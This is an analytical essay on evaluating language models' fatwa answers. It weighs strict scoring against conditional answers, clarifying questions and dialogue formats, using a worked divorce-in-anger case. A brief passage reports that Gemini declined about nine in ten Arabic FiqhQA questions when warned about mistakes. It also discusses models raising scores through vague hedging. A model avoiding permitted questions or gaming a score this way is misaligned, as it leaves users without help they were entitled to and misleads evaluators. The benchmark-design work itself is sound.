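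A model that left out every condition could therefore average 8.0 if the judge deducted nothing else. GPT-5 averaged 8.05 on these items, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 7.60. A high average is thus compatible with omitting conditions, though these scores don't show that either model does so.

When the reference answer is an unconditional "yes", the conditional answer's score depends on whether the judge identifies the condition as correct under Islamic law. If it does, it might give full marks. But the rubric penalises "invented requirements", and the reference answer doesn't mention an ability to stand, so the judge could treat the condition as invented. A judge that gave half the points for the ruling, full points for conditions and clarity, and none for accuracy or directness would score the answer 5.

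The clarifying question would get no points for the ruling, and presumably none for conditions or directness. It could get one point for clarity and up to two for accuracy, since it states nothing false. The opposite ruling would probably get one point for clarity and one for directness. So asking the right question could score slightly more or slightly less than giving the opposite ruling.

Other benchmarks differ widely in how they score requests for facts. *IslamicLegalBench* gives 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a partly correct one, 0 for a wrong one and −1 if the model abstains. If the −1 counts toward the average and isn't only a code for refusals, a model would score higher by inventing a ruling than by asking for facts. *When and What to Ask* (2026) uses a scoring scheme designed for models that ask, and its judge leaves correctness blank for a clarifying question.

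### How reliable SAHM's scores are

Elbadry and colleagues checked their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, against two expert Arabic annotators on 200 random replies. Its scores correlated with theirs at 0.92, with a mean squared error of 0.41, which is good for a model judge. The two annotators also agreed closely with each other, with a kappa of 0.84.

The check is less reassuring about conditions in particular. A judge that scored 180 of the replies perfectly but overlooked missing conditions in the other 20, giving each 2 points too many, would have a mean squared error of 20 × 2² / 200 = 0.40, almost exactly the published figure. There is no evidence that Gemini did this, but the overall error doesn't rule it out. The 200 replies also came from three tasks, only one of which used fatwas.

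The researchers then had GPT-4o score the replies too. The table compares both judges' average scores on the fatwa items with the models' multiple-choice results.

| Model | Multiple choice | Free text, Gemini as judge | Free text, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.75% | 8.79 | 9.18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.90% | 9.17 | 9.32 |
| GPT-4o | 87.70% | 6.50 | 8.04 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.90% | 4.74 | 2.24 |
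| Gemma 3 27B | 80.65% | 5.18 | 7.35 |
| ALLaM-7B | 74.40% | 4.20 | 4.49 |

Elbadry and colleagues conclude that changing the judge preserves the models' rankings. That holds at the top, but Llama fell from seventh to twelfth of 14 models. GPT-4o also gave several mid-ranked models much higher scores than Gemini did, so a score of 5 or 7 on this test is hard to interpret without knowing which model was the judge.

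They also emphasise the gap between choosing a ruling and writing one. This gap may be small for the strongest models, since 91.75% correct on multiple choice and 8.79 out of 10 on free text are both high scores, though on different scales. Llama's results are much further apart, and guessing can't explain all of the difference. Even if it guessed whenever it didn't know, it must have known about 80% of the multiple-choice answers. In free text, a model also has to supply the justification and conditions, which the multiple-choice options may have given away.

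Some low free-text scores could also come from valid answers that differ from the reference. Elbadry and colleagues found that recognised schools give materially different rulings on 289 of the 2,000 test items (14.4%), and on 22% of the zakat items. They write that the reference answers present the valid alternatives in such cases and that the rubric accepts any legitimate ruling. But the printed rubric has no instruction to do so. Under that rubric, the judge compares the reply with the reference answer, so a valid alternative could be marked down if the reference omits it.

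They also examined 500 wrong answers and concluded that the models had made real mistakes rather than simply followed another school. But their annotators judged those answers against the reference, so if a question had lost a deciding fact, a ruling that was right for another questioner would still have looked like a mistake. The paper does not report how many items have rulings that depend on the questioner's circumstances.

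### Why the models write so much

Elbadry and colleagues report that the models' fatwas were four to six times as long as the human ones but not proportionally more accurate. They attribute the length to uncertainty, arguing that a model without confident knowledge adds text instead of giving a precise ruling.

Some of the extra text may instead cover cases that the question left open. The conditional answer about the seated worshipper is several times longer than "Yes, there is no harm in it", although a model giving it may be quite certain of the law. A mufti who answers in writing and cannot ask the questioner for details has the same reason to write more. *Sacred or Synthetic?* also reports that models often go beyond the question, and compares this to how muftis answer in practice, though the additions make scoring harder.

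The difference in length has other possible explanations. The instructions for SAHM's free-text fatwa items call for a detailed answer, with evidence where possible, so the models' answers were long partly because of the instructions. Cleaning had also removed the formal openings, closings and references from the human answers. Both would widen the difference even if no model was uncertain and no question was incomplete.

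The published comparison of length and accuracy can't separate these explanations, but a fairly small experiment could. Researchers would remove the request for detail from the instructions, then give each model two versions of every question that had lost a deciding fact, one with the fact still missing and one with it restored. Restoring the fact should shorten the replies if the models were covering the cases the missing fact left open, but should change the length much less if they were padding because they didn't know the law.

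Jurists could also label what the extra sentences contain. Rulings for other circumstances would support the idea that models are covering cases the question leaves open, while vague warnings and repetition would support Elbadry and colleagues. Asking each question repeatedly would give a separate measure of uncertainty. Wei and colleagues asked models the same question 100 times and found that the models' most consistent answers were more often correct. Uncertainty is the likelier explanation for a model's longest fatwas if its rulings on those questions keep changing, but not if it gives the same conditional answer every time.

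### The case for one strict answer

Strict scoring against a single answer lets people check the grades quickly and holds every model to the same standard. Wei and colleagues also value having a single number for comparing models, even an imperfect one. A ten-point rubric allows finer distinctions, but the two SAHM judges differed by more than 2 points on average for some models.

Strict scoring also keeps models from raising their scores by hedging. A model that answered every question with "it may be permitted or it may be forbidden" would always include the right ruling but never help anybody. Haas and colleagues changed their rules partly so that listing guesses would not improve a model's score. Models could use clarifying questions in a similar way if every one earned credit. Gemini declined nine in ten Arabic FiqhQA questions once the prompt warned it about mistakes, so a model can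 easily learn to avoid answering.

These arguments work well for the reference ruling and the opposite ruling, which any of the three schemes can tell apart. They are weaker for the conditional answer because it can be wrong, whereas a vague hedge such as "it may be permitted or forbidden" fits any outcome. "Permitted if he is too weak to get up, forbidden if he is lazy" gives each worshipper one ruling. A model that replied "permitted if he is in a hurry, forbidden if he is ill" would deserve no credit. A scorer could tell these two conditional answers apart only with a reference answer that includes the conditions.

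Al-Qabisi, the jurist who thought conditional answers taught people to cheat, might have partly agreed with strict scoring. But he preferred to ask about the circumstances first, which also earns no credit under strict scoring.

A penalty for wrong answers would partly fix this. Wei and colleagues suggest a scheme with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no attempt and −p for a wrong one. If the commonest ruling is right for a share m of the people who might have asked, a model that always gives it will average

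m − p × (1 − m)

A model that asks for more facts scores 0, so asking is the better choice whenever the penalty p is greater than m / (1 − m). In the earlier made-up example of the fasting men, 60% were old enough to get a "yes", so asking is better if a wrong answer loses more than 1.5 points. For the question about eating an animal that died by itself, where one person in a hundred was starving, the penalty would have to be more than 99. No single penalty suits both questions, and p does not account for how much harm the wrong answer would do.

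The strongest defence of strict scoring is that SimpleQA was never meant for incomplete questions. It required every question to specify its own scope and have "a single, indisputable answer". A question could ask in which city or at which company Barack and Michelle Obama met, but not where they met, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right. SimpleQA estimates that about 3% of its items still had problems after these checks, most commonly ambiguous wording.

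The same rule would change the question about al-Fatiha to "May a worshipper who is too weak to get up in time recite part of al-Fatiha sitting down?" The flat "yes" is then correct for everyone the question describes, and the flat "no" is wrong. A model that still asks whether the worshipper can stand has missed a fact stated in the question and should get no credit for asking.

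## Writing test questions that record the deciding facts

SimpleQA required writers to fill in any missing details before a question went into the test. Builders of fatwa tests could follow the same rule, but they would first need to know which facts a question lacks, and the archive may not contain those facts. Divorce is a good subject for trying this because the ruling can depend on what the husband said, what he meant, how angry he was and whether he had divorced his wife before.

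### A divorce spoken in anger

In IslamWeb's *Effect of Anger on Divorce and Whether Saying "I Will Divorce You" Counts as Divorce* (2026), a wife writes that her husband has divorced her during fights on more than five occasions, and more than three times on each occasion. He told her clearly, "I am divorcing you", and once he included both their names. They reconciled every time. She asks whether they can reconcile again or whether the divorce already applies.

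A husband can generally take his wife back after a first or second divorce. After a third, he cannot lawfully remarry her until she has married another man in a genuine marriage and that marriage has ended. Whether he can take her back therefore depends on how many of his divorces took effect.

The mufti doesn't give a number. He advises the husband to consult a qualified scholar directly, because the husband knows best what he said and the scholar may need to ask about his intention and how angry he was. The mufti also gives some general rules. Divorce in anger is valid unless the man no longer knew what he was saying, though some scholars make finer distinctions. "I will divorce you" counts only if the husband meant an immediate divorce or if people commonly understand it that way. The husband doesn't have to name anyone, but he must direct the words at his wife.

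The rule about "I will divorce you" doesn't quite fit the letter, in which the husband says "I am divorcing you". The wife may have translated his words from another language, and the mufti may have suspected that the original was closer to the future tense. The mufti doesn't rule on the phrase she quotes, so even the husband's exact words are uncertain.

Muftis also disagree about anger. The Jordanian Iftaa' Board's *Divorce Given in Anger and Bid'aa/Innovative Divorce* (2015) distinguishes three levels. A man who is no longer aware of his words cannot divorce his wife, and a mildly angry man can. If a man is extremely angry but hasn't completely lost his reason, most scholars count the divorce. The Board rules that it doesn't take effect, in line with Jordanian law. IslamWeb's undated fatwa *Husband Gave Divorce in Anger 3 Times but Did Not Intend It* agrees with the Board, which is hard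 to reconcile with the rule the same website gave in April 2026.

The school alone doesn't determine the ruling. A Hanafi answer, SeekersGuidance's *What is the Ruling of Three Divorces in the State of Anger*, counts the divorce of the man in the middle and cites Ibn Abidin's main commentary among its sources. The Iftaa' Board quotes the same commentary to support the opposite view. Patel, in *Does Divorce Said In Anger Still Count As A Valid Divorce?*, also cites it, and counts any divorce from a husband who was sane and aware. A test question about anger therefore needs to give the school, the issuing body and the date.

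### The finished record

The table rebuilds the wife's question as a test item, with her wording lightly edited.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | My husband has divorced me in anger on more than five occasions, more than three times on each. He said "I am divorcing you", and once he used both our names. We reconciled every time. Can we reconcile again, or is the divorce final? |
| Stated facts | Anger; number of occasions; repetition; the quoted phrase; names used once; reconciliation each time |
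| Facts the mufti assumed | A valid marriage; a sane adult husband acting freely |
| Missing facts | The husband's exact words and language; what he meant; whether he knew what he was saying each time; how people where he lives understand the words |
| School | Unknown |
| Issuing body | IslamWeb; mufti unnamed |
| Date and place | 15 April 2026; website based in Qatar; couple's country unknown |
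| Reference ruling | No single ruling on this marriage. The husband should consult a scholar; the general rules apply with their conditions |
| Changes that would alter the ruling | Explicit words, and he knew what he was saying on three or more occasions: final. He never knew what he was saying: no divorce took effect. He said only "I will divorce you", as a threat, and people there take it as one: no divorce took effect |

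The row of assumed facts is an inference, because the mufti doesn't list his assumptions. A jurist would need to check that row and the new items below.

Some archives never recorded the facts the mufti needed. A test builder can use these questions in a format that allows for missing facts, or invent the facts and label them as invented. The builder shouldn't guess the missing facts, such as what a husband probably said. If a mufti gave an unconditional ruling and nobody can work out which facts he relied on, the builder shouldn't use that ruling as a reference answer.

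Whether a fact matters can also depend on the other facts. The husband repeated the words on each occasion, and muftis disagree about whether that makes one divorce or several. IslamWeb's *Doubts about a Major Irrevocable Divorce* counts "divorced, divorced, divorced" as one if the husband didn't intend three. The undated IslamWeb fatwa supports the majority view that three divorces on one occasion count as three, while the Iftaa' Board counts them as one. If the husband knew what he was saying on all five occasions, the divorce is final under any of these rules, but if he knew only once, whether the marriage is over could depend on the repetition.

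### Full facts and one answer

In the simplest format, the writer supplies every deciding fact and the model gives one ruling. An item based on the fatwa could read:

"A husband told his wife 'You are divorced' once on each of three occasions over several years. He was angry but knew what he was saying. He validly took her back after the first and second divorces. Treat a divorce in anger as valid if the husband knows what he is saying. Is the divorce now final?"

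The answer is yes, and the model gets one point or none. The item states the rule on anger so that the model doesn't have to guess which mufti's view to apply. To test knowledge of the rule, a builder can instead name the fatwa's issuing body and date.

This format measures whether a model can apply the law to known facts, but not whether it would have noticed that a fact was missing. It is the easiest of the four to score, but a jurist still has to spend time writing the questions, because the letter doesn't supply the explicit words, the husband's awareness or a clear count of the divorces.

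Even this kind of scoring can go badly wrong. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine tests in which models apply written rules to cases. In a test on US tax law, the scoring program deleted decimal points, so it read a model's answer of $259,487.13 as $25,948,713. It also rejected every answer when the correct amount was zero. After Xiao and Cai fixed both faults and rescored the same replies, three models that had each had 8 or 9 of 96 answers accepted now had between 87 and 91. A test builder can catch faults like these by running the scorer on a few handwritten replies, some right and some wrong, before testing any model.

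### Pairs that differ in one fact

A second version of the item could change only the third occasion: "He was so angry that he no longer knew what he was saying." Now only two divorces have taken effect, and the correct answer is no. The model receives the two versions separately and gets a point only if it answers both correctly.

Pairing questions that have opposite answers exposes models that always give the same ruling. In Ammon News' *537 actual divorces with 1,636 non-factual cases in Jordan*, a spokesman for the country's fatwa department says that in the first half of one Ramadan the department found that 537 divorces had taken effect and 1,636 had not. A system that always answered "no divorce" would agree with about 75% of those rulings without using any of the facts. On the pairs, it would get half the questions right but score zero, because a pair counts only if both answers are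 right. A system that guessed at random would score about 25%.

A third version can change a fact that shouldn't matter, such as whether the husband used both their names. The ruling stays the same, so a model that changes its answer is reacting to any new detail instead of applying the law.

Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *ConditionalQA*, used a similar method for a test on British government policies. When a question's answer depended on a condition, they hired people to rewrite the user's situation to include that condition. They then sent the new questions back to be answered. This produced 325 of the dataset's 3,427 questions.

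Answering each version from scratch matters because an old answer may not fit a new question. Xiao and Cai describe two ConditionalQA items about Lucy, an employee who is going to a grievance meeting. One asks who can accompany her. The answer is a colleague, a union representative, and, if the employer's procedure allows it, a relative or an adviser from a charity. The other asks who else can come besides the colleague and the union representative, if the employer allows it. Its reference answer still lists those two people and makes the adviser conditional on the employer's permission, which the question already assumes, so a model that answered the second question correctly would lose marks.

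A second version of a question takes only a sentence or so of extra writing, but a jurist has to work out the ruling again. Pairs make memorisation less useful, because a model that recalls one published ruling will get at most one version right.

### A conditional answer, scored case by case

In the third format, the model receives the wife's question with its gaps and has to cover the possibilities. The reference answer is a list of cases. Four of them might be:

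| Case | Conditions | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explicit words; he knew what he was saying on at least three occasions | Final |
| 2 | Explicit words; he never knew what he was saying | No divorce |
| 3 | Only "I will divorce you"; he didn't mean an immediate divorce; people there don't understand it as one | No divorce |
| 4 | Only "I will divorce you"; he meant an immediate divorce; he knew what he was saying on at least three occasions | Final |

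The scoring formula from Sun and colleagues can be adapted to these cases:

Score = γ × (1/n) × Σ (R × F1)

Here n is the number of reference cases. For each one, R is 1 if the model gives the right ruling and 0 if it doesn't. F1 combines the share of the model's conditions that are correct with the share of the required conditions that the model names. The factor γ is normally 1. If the model gives m cases, with m greater than n, γ falls to e^(1 − m/n).

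Suppose a model gets cases 1 and 2 completely right, gives the right ruling in case 3 but leaves out local usage, and omits case 4. It names two of the three conditions in case 3, so its F1 there is 0.8 and its total is (1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0) / 4 = 0.70. A model that answers only "the divorce is final" gets zero because it names no conditions. One that gives all four cases but adds two invented ones gets 0.61. The formula therefore gives credit for conditional answers without rewarding vague hedging, which was the main worry about crediting them.

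The format measures whether a model can identify which facts matter and what follows from each. Writing an item takes longer because a jurist has to rule on every case. Scoring is also harder. Sun and colleagues had models choose conditions from the policy document, so a program could check their choices. A model answering the wife would write conditions in its own words, and a model judge would have to match them to the list.

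Builders should report the results for conditional items separately. Only 803 of the ConditionalQA questions have conditional answers, and the best models in 2021 got their highest overall scores by never naming a condition. The strongest model, FiD, scored 35.0% on the whole test with conditions included in the scoring, but only 4.7% on the conditional questions. People with little training scored 73.3% on the whole test and 48.3% on the conditional questions, so the task is difficult for humans too.

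Researchers still use the ConditionalQA dataset. *KGCaRe* (2026), for example, tests a question-answering system of the same name on it, and describes the relevant conditions as often buried in different sections of a document. Xiao and Cai ran three recent models on 285 of the questions and scored the answers without their conditions. Haiku 5.5 got 58.6%, GPT6 Luna 47.9% and Gemma 4 31B 47.2%. These figures count unusable replies as zero. The official scorer leaves them out, which would have raised Gemma's score to 58.0%. In a fatwa test, a scorer that expected only rulings could leave out clarifying questions in the same way.

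*CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers questions that don't come with one document setting out the conditions. It contains 200 ambiguous questions, such as who was king of England in 1688. The answer is James II before the Glorious Revolution and William III after it. Each item lists the conditions, the answer under each, and the Wikipedia passages that support it. Earlier datasets split ambiguous questions into several precise ones or put all the answers into one long paragraph. *CondAmbigQA* scores conditions and answers separately, which shows whether a model missed the distinction or got the facts wrong.

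In their experiments, a small model, Qwen2.5, scored 0.13 out of 1 when it answered directly, 0.30 when it had to identify the conditions first, and 0.39 when it was given the correct conditions. Two of the other small models showed a similar pattern. If this carries over to fatwas, telling a model to list the deciding facts before ruling could help considerably. But these models are old, and another model scored the answers.

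A conditional answer can cover many combinations of facts with a few cases. Three levels of anger on each of five occasions give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, but most lead to the same few rulings because only the number of effective divorces matters. A jurist can group the combinations by that number and then add cases for the disputed points, such as repeated words. In ConditionalQA, 672 of the 1,090 conditional answers have just one condition.

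Builders also need to limit the reference answer to cases a mufti would realistically need to ask about. Li and colleagues criticise a model's answer to "Who wrote Hamlet?" partly because it omitted alternative theories of authorship. A fatwa test with that standard would reward long lists of unlikely cases.

### A dialogue with hidden facts

The fourth format tests whether a model asks for a missing fact. Saeidi, Bartolo and colleagues (2018) introduced this task with the ShARC dataset in *Interpretation of Natural Language Rules in Conversational Machine Reading*. In one example, someone working for an employer in Canada asks whether he must keep paying UK National Insurance. The rule requires payment only for the first 52 weeks abroad, so the system has to ask how long he has been away.

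To build ShARC, annotators wrote questions that left out necessary facts, then asked follow-up questions, which a program answered yes or no at random. Other annotators filled in the branches that the random answers had missed. This produced a tree of possible conversations for each of 948 rules. Together the trees contain 6,058 points at which a system has to reply, or about six per rule. This is further evidence that the number of combinations stays manageable, since a conversation ends as soon as the answer is clear.

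Random answers wouldn't suit the divorce case. The program might report that the husband didn't know what he was saying but meant every word. It would be better to write a fact sheet for each item, for example:

- He said "You are divorced" in Arabic, once on each of three occasions.
- He knew what he was saying the first two times but not the third.
- He validly took her back after the first and second divorces.

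The model starts with the wife's question and the rule on anger. It can ask for facts or give a ruling. A program playing the questioner answers only from the sheet and replies "I don't know" to anything else. The test ends when the model rules or refers the couple to a scholar.

Three results are worth reporting separately: the share of deciding facts the model obtained before ruling, whether the ruling was correct, and how many questions it asked. A combined score would hide the difference between a model that obtained the facts but misapplied the law and one that guessed correctly. The builder should also write a second sheet with the opposite outcome, so that a model can't pass by always giving the same ruling.

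*Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) describes a similar test, BeNYfits, in which a model questions a user and decides whether he is eligible for public benefits, in as few turns as possible. One job programme accepts people who meet any of several requirements, including having been in foster care. Once a user says that he was in foster care, a good model doesn't ask about the other requirements. A model dealing with the divorce should likewise stop asking once it knows that three divorces took effect.

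The fact sheet must not determine whether the model should ask a question. Xiao and Cai found two ShARC items that give the system exactly the same text, but the reference answer is "No" in one and a clarifying question in the other. Only an annotation the system can't see distinguishes them. They found just five records with this kind of conflict, none in the final test set, so it hardly affects ShARC's results. A builder who hid facts on a larger scale could easily repeat the mistake.

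Saeidi and colleagues built ShARC in two weeks for about $1,800, paying 15 cents per opening question, 11 cents per piece of dialogue and 20 cents per written scenario. Jurists would cost far more. This format is probably the most expensive of the four, since it needs several fact sheets per question and a program that answers reliably.

The table shows how four imaginary systems would do in each format.

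| System | Full facts | Pairs | Conditional answer | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the commonest ruling | Partly correct | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Knows the law but doesn't notice gaps | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Lists the cases correctly but never asks | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Asks well but misapplies the law | Fails | Fails | Fails | Obtains the facts, gives the wrong ruling |

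### Marking the deciding facts

All four formats depend on knowing which facts matter. Two scholars could establish this as follows:

1. Each reads the complete question and answer from the archive, not a cleaned version, without seeing the other's notes.
2. Each lists the facts that would change the ruling and writes down the changed ruling for each one.
3. Each marks every fact as stated, assumed by the mufti or missing.
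4. Each labels the item as dependent on the questioner's facts or independent of them.
5. Someone else calculates how well the two agree, and only then do the scholars discuss their differences.

Writing down the changed ruling prevents vague answers. A scholar who thinks the husband's age might matter has to state what the ruling would be if he were older. Malaviya and colleagues similarly required that the answers to their follow-up questions affect the best reply.

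Suppose two scholars label 200 fatwas. They both label 90 as dependent and 70 as independent. Of the remaining 40, the first scholar alone labels 25 as dependent and the second scholar alone labels 15. They agree on 80%, which Cohen's kappa adjusts for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.80, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The first scholar chose "dependent" for 57.5% of the fatwas and the second for 52.5%, so p_e is 0.575 × 0.525 + 0.425 × 0.475, or about 0.50. Kappa is therefore about 0.60.

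Only the 70 fatwas that both scholars labelled independent should count as independent. Wrongly labelling a fatwa independent is the more harmful mistake, because the test will then penalise models for asking a sensible question. Wrongly labelling one dependent only means that somebody writes conditions it didn't need. If each scholar overlooked a deciding fact in 20% of cases, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would overlook it in only 4%.

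Scholars who trained in the same place will probably make related mistakes. Two scholars from one city might both assume that "I will divorce you" is only a threat, because everyone around them does. The scholars should come from different countries, and preferably different schools, at least for items on family law, oaths and contracts.

The builder can also use the 40 disputed fatwas. If one scholar noticed a fact that the other missed, the two can correct the record. If they disagree about the law, the builder can record both views, name their sources, and keep the item out of the single-answer format. Forcing the scholars to agree would hide a real disagreement, such as the one about the extremely angry husband.

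ShARC gives some idea of what agreement to expect. Three annotators decided whether the right reply was yes, no or a follow-up question. Their kappa was 0.71 by one measure, and pairs of annotators averaged 0.82. Scholars marking fatwas may well agree less, because they would have to supply much of the law from memory, while the ShARC annotators had a short rule in front of them. Training also matters. Expert checkers approved about 89 of 100 scenarios from ShARC workers who had passed a qualification test, and about 38 of 100 from workers who hadn't taken it.

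The main difficulty is the time required. Li and colleagues report that people needed up to 15 to 20 minutes for each CondAmbigQA question when working alone, and 5 to 7 when GPT-4o wrote a first draft. At those rates, two scholars working through 500 fatwas would need roughly 250 to 330 hours in total without drafts, or 80 to 120 with them, and complicated divorces would presumably take longer. But if both scholars start from the same draft, they may miss the same fact, and their agreement will look better than it should. Using the model only after they have marked the facts would save less time but keep their judgments independent.

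A program can find some mistakes by looking for identical questions with different answers. Xiao and Cai did this for PolicyGuardBench, a test of whether recorded actions break a policy, and found 279 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels. In a fatwa test, such a conflict would suggest that an editor had removed a deciding fact or that two muftis disagreed. The check can't find a lost fact in a question that appears only once.

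### Keeping the facts without the person

Recording more facts about questioners creates a privacy problem. People write to muftis about their marriages, debts and illnesses, and a detailed record could let a relative or neighbour recognise them. Even if an archive has already published the question, the questioner may not want it in a widely copied dataset.

An editor can usually keep the legally relevant part of a detail and remove the rest. In the undated IslamWeb fatwa, the wife says her waiting period, the time after a divorce before she can remarry, ends on 20 June. The ruling may depend on whether the period has ended, but not on the date itself, so the editor can write "her waiting period has not yet ended". The editor can usually remove names, job titles and exact ages too, unless one of them affects the ruling.

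Places are harder to edit because a town's name can help identify the questioner, but local usage can also determine what a phrase means. The editor could replace the town with a description of the custom, such as "People where they live understand this phrase as an immediate divorce." That works for the full-facts and pairs formats. In the other two formats, it would reveal the fact the model is supposed to think of, so naming only the country would be a better compromise.

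Elbadry and colleagues kept web addresses so that others could trace each SAHM item to its source, but an address also leads anyone to the unedited question. A builder could keep the addresses in a separate file for auditors. *IslamicLegalBench* already restricts access by releasing only 20% of its items to the public, though the purpose is to keep the rest out of models' training data.

Some combinations of facts will identify a family even without names or places. The safest course then is to keep the legal structure and invent a new story around it. ConditionalQA did not have this problem because people made up its questions. But invented questions may be tidier than real ones, so a test that used only invented questions would be a weaker guide to how models handle actual letters.

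### What a letter can't replace

Some muftis would object that no written record is good enough for a case like this. IslamWeb gives its general rules on divorce in four points, but it advised the husband to speak to a scholar directly. Jordan's General Iftaa' Department (2023) doesn't answer divorce cases over the phone, because the subject is so sensitive, or through its website, because the husband has to visit a mufti and explain every detail. SeekersGuidance gives a general Hanafi answer and then tells the couple to describe the husband's state to reliable local scholars.

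These statements are about letters, websites and phone calls, but the same reasoning applies to a chatbot that has only the wife's message. However, the Jordanian department gave 22,743 of its 28,294 fatwas by phone in the first half of that Ramadan, according to Ammon News. It evidently considers a phone call enough for most questions and treats divorce as an exception.

A test can accommodate this view by accepting a referral as correct when the record has no ruling on the individual case. But a model that sent every questioner to a scholar would not help someone asking when the dawn prayer begins. A referral on the divorce item should earn full credit only if it also identifies what the scholar needs to find out: the husband's exact words, what he meant by them, and whether he knew what he was saying each time.

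Even the dialogue format leaves out part of a mufti's work. The answers on the fact sheet are always true, but a husband who wants his wife back has a reason to claim that he was too angry to know what he was saying. Al-Qabisi worried about this kind of dishonesty a thousand years ago. A mufti who meets the couple can question them further, compare their accounts or send them to a court, and none of the four formats tests whether a model would do any of this when needed.
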